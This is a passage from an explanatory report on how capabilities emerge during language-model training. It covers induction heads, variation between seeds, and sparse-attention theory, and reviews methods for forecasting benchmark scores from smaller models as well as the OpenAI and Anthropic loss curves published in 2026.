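B is the number of sequences per step, and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps; with 512 sequences of the same length, it gives about 780. Varying the parameter count from 50 million to 7 billion made no significant difference, and three seeds gave nearly the same results in each of six settings.

Induction heads also need text that repeats itself reliably. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial text based on word-pair statistics from the web. They found no induction heads when a repeated token had the same successor as before only 10 percent of the time, however often tokens were repeated. But a model can change suddenly without a sudden change in the data. According to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the examples that most encourage induction heads are spread evenly over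 training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the examples in the period when the heads normally appear.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in models using about a billion parameters per token, the induction circuit was complete after 20 to 23 billion tokens of one dataset, but after only about 6 billion of another. The same models also learned to direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, which took 10 to 20 times as long as the induction circuit on the first dataset. This attention pattern formed abruptly in one model and gradually in the others.

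### Skills that appear at different steps

Other skills vary more between seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each. With the originals, that makes ten runs per size. Baherwani and colleagues searched each run's saved checkpoints for the first one where the model's most probable next token for a given prompt was correct.

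One prompt repeated a string without its last token, which the model had to supply. All 20 runs with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at widely different training steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The researchers found the same trend with prompts that required completing a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, or working out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient. They argue that this explains the results of Zhao and colleagues, because if larger models tend to learn a skill earlier, more of them will have it by the end of training.

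The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints, so the jump was not an artifact of counting only the top answer. But after the first 1,000 steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart. The rise may have been gradual within that interval, which is less than 1 percent of the run.

To find out what had changed, the researchers transplanted attention patterns between checkpoints. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the skill and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern at a time with the one recorded from the later checkpoint, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. Transplanting the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the gain. The earlier checkpoint kept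 its own weights, so it could already do most of the remaining calculation once its attention was on the right tokens. For the repeated string, one of the heads attended to the preceding token and another to the token to be copied, much as in an induction head.

The test somewhat favors the selected heads, because the researchers chose them by their effect on the same prompt. In the 410-million-parameter model, two different copying prompts shared an average of 6 of their 16 selected heads, compared with one or two expected by chance, so the heads are partly specific to the prompt. A model also learned different prompts of the same task at different training steps, so its score on a benchmark with many such questions would rise more gradually than its probability of answering any one of them correctly.

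### Why sparse patterns take so long to learn

In a sparse attention pattern, a head concentrates on a few of the many tokens available. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analyze a simple model that must use one of T tokens and ignore the rest. At first, attention is spread evenly, so the relevant token has a weight of only 1/T and hardly affects the answer. The model is therefore slow to learn what to do with that token. Until it has learned some of this, paying more attention to the token doesn't improve the answer. Once both have made some progress, each speeds up the other and the loss drops. The time before the drop is approximately

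(√d T/2) ln(ε √d T)

where d is the number of values that represent each token and ε is the share of the initial loss that must disappear. With d = 64 and ε = 0.8, going from 256 to 512 tokens makes the wait 2.2 times as long.

Ordinary small transformers followed the same trend with different exponents. In a task that requires an induction head, the model saw a list of pairs and then had to give the partner of one item. Doubling the number of pairs made the wait almost five times as long, possibly because two sparse patterns had to develop together. Repeating the relevant item in the text cut the wait to as little as a quarter, but too much repetition led the models to learn shortcuts that failed on ordinary lists.

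Input length can determine whether a model learns the same task smoothly, abruptly or not at all. Baherwani and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on rows of colored cells, where each cell's color depends on three neighboring cells in the row above. Each sequence had 16 rows and followed one of 256 rules, which the model had to infer from the earlier rows. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and with 512 cells per row it did not improve in 10,000 steps. When they biased every attention head toward the relevant cells, the flat stretch lasted only about 100 steps at any row length.

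In their other task, each output bit was the parity of a fixed selection of input bits. One-layer models could learn every version with 8 input bits. With 16, they had the most trouble when each output depended on about half of the inputs. With 32, they learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single input or on all of them. One likely reason is the number of possible selections, since there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, but only 16 ways to choose one and one way to choose them all. Here too, biasing the heads toward the right inputs let the model learn quickly.

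Adding heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so more heads are more likely to find it. They did not test this directly, and earlier parity experiments by Barak and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that networks search at random. When Baherwani and colleagues split a fixed total width of 128 into 128 tiny heads, the model learned the parity task quickly but was slow on the colored cells, probably because each head was too small to store information about the rule. More parameters don't always make a pattern easier to learn. Extra layers helped with the cells but made the parity task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps.

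### Copy heads as a phase transition

A copy head attends to the preceding token, which is the first step of an induction head. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie and colleagues calculate which attention pattern is most probable in a one-layer network that must copy this token. In their Bayesian method, a pattern's probability depends on how well it fits the data and how many settings of the weights produce it. The two-valued perceptron has a similar trade-off between fitting the examples and the number of available solutions.

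The control parameter is the number of training sequences, P, and the order parameter measures how strongly the network attends to the preceding token. With standard softmax attention, the first-order transition arises from two competing states. One spreads attention almost evenly, and the other concentrates it on the preceding token. In the main example, the second state becomes more probable at about 300 sequences, and the order parameter jumps. With linear attention, the network first goes through a continuous transition to attending equally to all tokens, then shifts gradually toward the preceding one.

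Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition gives no advance signal, but their calculation compares networks that have finished training on different amounts of data, so it doesn't rule out hidden progress within a single run. In the simple model of Zucchet and colleagues, the weights that process the relevant token begin to improve before attention shifts toward it. Lavie and colleagues' theory also doesn't explain why results differ between seeds, since all the softmax networks in the experiment reached the most probable state. It describes a single head that receives the correct answer for every position in a random sequence, whereas real language models have many heads and learn from structured text.

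### Reruns of larger models

Average scores usually differ less between seeds than these experiments might suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues found similar benchmark accuracy across runs of the same size, except for two outliers among their 50 runs. Both outliers had 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in the loss during training. Some benchmarks could hardly have shown a difference, because models of every size scored no better than chance. Even runs with similar accuracy gave different answers, and their agreement on individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect. In these same runs, Baherwani and colleagues found that some models lacked a skill that others of the same size had, so stable averages can hide large differences in particular skills.

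Results from retraining larger models are mixed. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from eight seeds and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), models with 3 billion parameters trained from three seeds scored within 1.6 points of one another on a grammar test. The largest models that researchers retrained from scratch in any of these experiments had 7 billion parameters. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used them to measure how far apart two scores must be before the difference is likely to reflect more than the seed. According to van der Wal and colleagues, there were ten of these models, each trained on 210 billion tokens.

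Other researchers have repeated only the last stage of training, which takes much less compute. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three seeds of reinforcement learning on programming problems gave a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 percentage point for 7-billion-parameter models and less than half a point for 32-billion-parameter models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found much larger differences between three seeds when it fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model. As in the MMLU experiment, the unstable behavior was following an answer format. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent, while the language and length of the model's reasoning barely changed.

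None of these experiments retrained a frontier model from scratch. The skills that split most clearly between seeds were narrow, such as copying a string or adding numbers longer than those in the training data, and nobody has shown that more complex abilities in larger models split the same way. Three seeds are too few to rule this out, because if 90 percent of runs acquire a skill, all three will have it 73 percent of the time.

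## Forecasting benchmark scores from smaller models

Chance limits how accurately developers can forecast the result of a single training run. But if most abilities improve gradually with scale, developers should still be able to roughly estimate a large model's performance from smaller ones. They have published such forecasts since 2023, with mixed results.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

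The usual method has two steps. The developer first fits a curve of loss against training compute to small models and extends it to the planned model's compute. The loss is normally measured on the benchmark's correct answers rather than on general text. The developer then fits an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a score. The S shape suits a benchmark on which weak models score near chance and strong ones approach a ceiling.

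Suppose that small models take a four-option exam, and their loss on the correct answers follows

L = 0.4 + 0.8 (C/10^20)^−0.1

where C is training compute in arithmetic operations. Suppose also that the score depends on the loss as

score = 25% + 70%/(1 + exp(20(L − 0.75)))

so it starts at the level of guessing and levels off at 95 percent. The last column of the table uses a different S-curve, with a ceiling of 60 percent and 0.785 in place of 0.75.

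| Compute | Loss on correct answers | Score, 95% ceiling | Score, 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.20 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10^21 | 1.04 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 10^22 | 0.90 | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| 10^23 | 0.80 | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| 10^24 | 0.72 | 70.7% | 52.7% |
| 10^25 | 0.65 | 86.2% | 57.7% |

Up to 10^22 operations, the two curves differ by at most 0.1 points. On an exam with 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score of 28 percent by 1.4 points. A developer with only these small models therefore couldn't tell whether the largest model would score 58 or 86 percent, even with a perfect forecast of its loss. Very small models are enough to forecast loss, but converting loss into a score requires some models that score well above guessing.

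Small errors in the loss also affect the forecast most where the score is rising fastest. On the first curve, an error of 0.03 in the loss changes the forecast by about 9 points at 10^24 operations but barely changes it at 10^21.

### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two early forecasts, one of which was for GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, made shortly after the run started and without any partial results, was very accurate.

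The other forecast was of the HumanEval pass rate, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Instead of the S-curve, it used the assumption that the average of −log(pass rate) over a set of problems falls as a power of compute. If this average is 4 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, it is 0.5 after a thousandfold increase, and the typical pass rate rises from 2 to 61 percent. Hu and colleagues later fitted a similar formula to their PassUntil results.

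OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. Its chart for the third-easiest group shows a close match between the prediction and the result. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method works only for problems that every model can solve at least once in many attempts, so OpenAI was forecasting how much an existing ability would improve.

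The GPT-4 Technical Report gives an example of a trend that reversed. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model judges whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on the task as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations and fitted a straight line to their loss on the correct answers of ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. It then extended this line to the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small runs. The forecast of this model's score was only slightly too low.

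To fit the S-curve, the paper added the older Llama 2 models, which used much more compute than the small runs. The largest Llama 2 model used about a 45th of the new model's compute, so the second step involved much less extrapolation than the first. The Llama 2 models also had different training data and split text into tokens differently, which could have shifted the curve but apparently did little harm here. The paper shows a forecast only for ARC Challenge, so it doesn't establish how often the method works.

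### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which the link between compute and score weakens. They gave twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to five model families and measured, question by question, how closely each stage of the scoring followed compute:

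1. The model assigns the correct answer a probability among everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90 percent of the questions.
2. The scoring program divides that probability by the total for all the listed options. The share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40 percent.
3. The model gets the point if the correct option has the largest share. This weakened the correlation again.

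The second stage factors in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose that moving to a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 1 percent and that of a wrong answer from 0.05 to 2 percent. If these are the only two options, the correct one's share falls from 67 to 33 percent. The larger model therefore misses a question that the smaller one got right, even though it is ten times as likely to write the correct answer.

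Even the correct option's share of the probability may not determine the score. If the correct option has 40 percent on a four-option question, the model is right when the other three have 20 percent each and wrong when one of them has 50 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, but for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not cancel this variation, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close in probability to the correct one. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so using it did not restore the correlation between scores and compute. Three of the same researchers had used the Brier score in 2023 to make apparent jumps disappear, so a measure can change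 smoothly and still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but had only preliminary evidence that this could work.

Meta could still forecast performance on the same benchmark because it predicted only the average score, and its S-curve already reflected how much probability wrong options usually get relative to correct ones at a given loss. Such a forecast can work even if most individual questions are unpredictable, as long as that relationship stays about the same in larger models.

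### Finetuning small models to find a threshold

Forecasters cannot fit an S-curve when every existing model scores at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by finetuning the models, which means training them further on examples of the task. The finetuned models rose above chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in development, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. More finetuning data moved this threshold to a still higher loss.

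The researchers measured the threshold for different amounts of finetuning data and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 2.2 with 10,000 finetuning examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. If it keeps falling by 0.1 with each tenfold reduction in examples, a model with 10 examples in its prompt should rise above guessing at a loss of 1.9. The actual formula also allows this relationship to curve.

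They tested the method on four benchmarks, fitting it to saved checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checking it against models with 7 and 13 billion. It predicted the threshold with the following lead, measured as the ratio between the compute of the first model past the threshold and that of the strongest model used in the forecast:

| Benchmark | Lead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
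| GSM8K, math word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

If the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years, these leads would be 7 to 15 months. Snell and colleagues contrast them with OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation, which concerned an ability that small models already had.

A prediction counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss, which is a generous margin. For APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which all Llama 2 models scored close to zero, the researchers predicted a threshold 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) to reach it. An error of 0.1 could therefore mean misjudging the required size by a factor of two or more, although many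 of their errors on the four benchmarks were much smaller. Nobody can check the APPS prediction because Meta did not train a larger Llama 2 model.

When Meta added the GSM8K training problems to the last stage of Llama 3's training, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24 percent on that benchmark, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. The larger model apparently already had the skill that the smaller one gained from the problems.

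It is still unclear why finetuning moves the threshold. Finetuning might speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or reveal an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Fitting across public model families

Each model family includes only a few sizes, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* combines 77 public models from 21 families. Because the families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, the paper looks for a few underlying abilities that explain the models' scores on standard benchmarks, instead of plotting scores directly against compute. A single general ability accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and three abilities together accounted for about 97 percent.

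Within each model family, the general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Scores on a new task followed an S-curve in a weighted sum of the three abilities. The researchers fitted these curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. On four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, they could often use models that did only slightly better than guessing to predict where scores would start to climb. They registered their predictions in May 2024, and these held up well when checked that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

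The method also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models. This prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, so it showed that agent scores can be predicted from other scores, but not that anyone could have predicted them before OpenAI trained the model. To forecast the scores of a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster also has to predict its underlying abilities from its training compute and how efficiently its model family turns compute into ability.

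Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use an even larger collection of about 7,000 models to estimate the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. They fit an S-curve, aiming for about 98 percent of models to score below it. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period still held for models from the next few months, with the share of models below it within 2 percentage points of that target. On hard math problems, later models scored above the earlier curve with the same compute. The researchers compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so they tested whether the curves last over time, not whether they extend to larger models.

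They also found that models fresh from pretraining, the initial training on general text, already scored close to the best attainable on knowledge tests but far below it on math and instruction following. A forecast based on pretraining alone would miss much of the eventual improvement on the latter two.

### How often a simple trend holds

A few good forecasts might only show that researchers picked tasks that suit the method. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39 percent), scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose.

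Some of the 61 percent of tasks may still be possible to forecast. An S-curve could describe some of the tasks whose scores rise late, though it would be hard to fit before the rise begins. The figure also depends on which tasks and models the earlier study included.

Ordinary experimental choices could also reverse a result, which is more worrying for forecasters. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure each model's loss on the same sample. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection looked better than models trained on C4, another web collection, when the sample came from C4. When the sample was computer code, the models trained on C4 looked better.

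Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found clearly different trends on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in the other, where the models had fewer answers to choose from. BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend measured in one setup may therefore not hold in another, even on a benchmark with the same name.

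### Learning to forecast from past training runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to forecast benchmark scores from the history of other models' training runs, without assuming a particular curve. The transformer takes the scores from the first 20 percent of a run, along with the probabilities the model being trained gives to 256,000 pieces of text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80 percent. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to each task, even though the S-curves had the advantage of using the true future losses.

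The network learned from training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, but it also worked on models with up to 12 billion and on a 7-billion-parameter model that was not a pure transformer. Its error was no higher on 13 tasks left out of its training. About 90 percent of the improvement over S-curve forecasts came from using the history of scores, and the rest came from the individual token probabilities.

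An error of 2 points is less impressive on tests where scores hardly vary. On MMLU, the network was off by 2.0 points, but always guessing the average score from the training runs was off by only 3.9. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the network was off by 0.5 points and guessing the average was off by 6.6, so the network had learned much more about that test.

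Hu and colleagues also used the network to predict which of two runs would end with the higher score. It was right 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the S-curves. This could help a developer decide which run to continue, but it requires data from the first fifth of the run, so it can't be used before training starts to predict what a model will be able to do.

Internal signals can also help predict when a capability will appear during a training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) watched for the attention head that develops first and used it to predict, about 15 percent of the run in advance, when tiny transformers would learn to copy repeated text.

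### When equal loss means equal ability

Forecasts from loss assume that models with the same loss have about the same abilities. Du and colleagues found that this held on 12 benchmarks, but their models all had similar training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*LLMs on the Line*, 2025) tested the assumption with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They changed the training data, architecture, tokenizer, model size and training settings, one at a time where they could. Only the training data substantially changed how loss on general text related to loss on benchmark answers.

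They measured loss on the correct answers, not accuracy, so their result doesn't solve the problem of competing wrong options. One of their models never beat guessing on ARC Challenge, yet its loss followed the predicted curve throughout. A forecaster could have predicted that loss well without learning when the score would start to rise.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Small-Scale Experiments* to argue that researchers can compare architectures by loss alone, as long as they keep the training data fixed. They tested this on a few easy benchmarks, where two versions of the transformer had about the same accuracy whenever they had the same loss. They say this relationship does not hold when the training data differ, which matters because developers often change the data between model generations.

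They also found that many small-scale forecasts fail because settings such as the learning rate are poorly tuned. In the smallest models, with 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent in models with 134 million. When the researchers tried 4 combinations at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 they saw an accurate one.

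Such a search is feasible because a single run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But even well-tuned small models support only limited extrapolation. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, mainly because small models barely constrain the estimate of the loss that would remain at infinite scale.

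### Known tests and new abilities

Developers can forecast loss over a wide range of compute if they keep the training data and methods similar. They can also forecast average scores on established benchmarks fairly well. Averages are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks because unrelated errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 46 tasks were each off by 5 points in random directions, the forecast for the average would typically be off by about 0.7 points. The errors cancel less if they share a cause, such as a change in the training data.

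Forecasts for single tests are less reliable, but still useful once some models score above guessing. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) confirms that small models' accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably, and that a measure based on the probability of the correct answer usually gives smoother trends. For a test on which every model still guesses, the best evidence comes from Snell and colleagues' finetuning method, which can forecast the results of models trained with at most about four times as much compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that for new architectures and single training runs, developers often have neither models of several sizes nor useful benchmark scores.

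All these methods also need a test before they can forecast a score. Someone has to think of the ability, write questions and decide what counts as a correct answer, and finetuning also requires training examples. Developers cannot tell from the loss on general text which tests are missing. Keeping their older and smaller models can partly make up for a late test. If a large model shows an unexpected ability, developers can write a test for it, run it on all the earlier models at once, and use the results to forecast the next model's score.

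## The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

Developers seldom publish the losses of their largest models, so outsiders have had little chance to compare those losses with what the models can do. On November 22, 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's main models since GPT-3.5, and on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did the same for the Claude models. OpenAI's loss fell slowly for three years and then much faster in 2026, the year its models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

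### OpenAI's base models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare their models by loss. The published losses are for base models, which have been pretrained but have not gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

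GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives more exact figures for the newest models: 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, and 0.732 for a model it had not released. A fall from 0.99 to 0.761 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

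METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, analyzed the data two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

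The range is wide because only a few models came out after the break. The Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876. Most of the fall to 0.761 therefore came in the seven months between GPT-5.5's release in April 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether the slope became steeper or the loss fell in one or two large steps, each with a new base model.

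The chart also plots loss against dates, while scaling laws relate loss to parameters, data and compute. Loss can fall faster because a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently. On a chart of loss against compute, a model that only used more compute would lie on the same curve as earlier models, while one that used compute more efficiently would lie below it. Raschka (2026) asks for such a chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but OpenAI has not published one.

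Two statements hint that better methods mattered. Pachocki writes that a "similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, which implies there was one in 2026. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far less. That is less than three times what Meta used for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

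### Possible distortions

Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose each new token holds 5 percent more code. A model that predicts code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.956 instead of 0.91, because each token contains more to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be an improvement of about 0.05 over GPT-4, while the chart shows less than 0.01. In that case, loss fell faster before 2026 than the chart shows, and the later acceleration is smaller. The switch could not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

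OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. An unusually easy or hard sample is less of a concern than a narrow one, because every model is tested on the same text. Newer models may have trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, which would make their loss fall faster on this sample than on text in general. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this objection and suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely but possible.

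Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides a partial check. It measures the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrects for differences between tokenizers. The three losses were strongly correlated, and using one instead of another made little difference to the results. That weakens the objection about code, but these are other companies' models. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the same curve for ordinary text.

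### Anthropic's curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The table shows some of Anthropic's published losses, as 机器之心 reports them, and scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Date | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
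| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The table dates Fable 5.2 to November because Anthropic announced it that month, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), although 机器之心 dates it to September.

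Anthropic and OpenAI used different test data, so Anthropic's lower losses do not mean that its models predict text better. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, and only roughly.

METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The acceleration is much clearer with the unreleased models included. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by about 0.018 a year. In the seven months from Claude Mythos Preview (0.250 in April 2026) to the release of Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.013, or about 0.022 a year. If the period ends with the unreleased November model instead, the rate is about 0.04 a year. But that comparison starts with a released model and ends with an unreleased one, which makes the slope steeper because models are usually released some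 time after they are trained.

### Aggregate measures of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year once the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. A rise of 14 points a year from the 136.6 scored by o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, would have reached about 167 by then.

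Another measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year, and that public models have reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

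Those tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths on benchmarks with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, horizons estimated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A steady trend on benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to when a model can do a given job.

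Gains in ability and the fall in loss accelerated at different times. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration of the index to April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration of the time horizon to October 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The change coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. In early 2026, OpenAI's loss started to fall much faster, but METR found no matching break in either the Epoch index or its own.

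The OpenAI models in Anthropic's comparison show how loosely the two measures are connected:

| Model | Loss of base model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss hardly moved. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan attributes such gaps to large-scale reinforcement learning, which greatly improves a model's abilities but leaves the base model's loss almost unchanged. Writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower that loss either. Ivanov estimates that open models' index scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss (range 4.8 to 9.0), about half of the overall trend of 13.3 points.

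Each unit of loss reduction in 2026 also seems to have added less ability than before. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither a reasoning model, the index rose by 10 points as the loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added 50 points, but the index rose by only 27, and some of that probably came from reinforcement learning. The rate comes from only one pair of models, and equal steps on the index need not be equal gains in ability. Still, a fall in loss that was partly specific to code would produce such a shortfall.

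METR offered another explanation on December 5. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and the indexes let them use many. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the balance between this skill and the quality of the base model has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Scores could then rise steadily even if the two improved at different times. METR calls this a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

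An index without a break is weak evidence about any single ability, because an average over many tests can rise smoothly while the score on one of them jumps, as in the experiments with hundreds of parity tasks.

### Research mathematics

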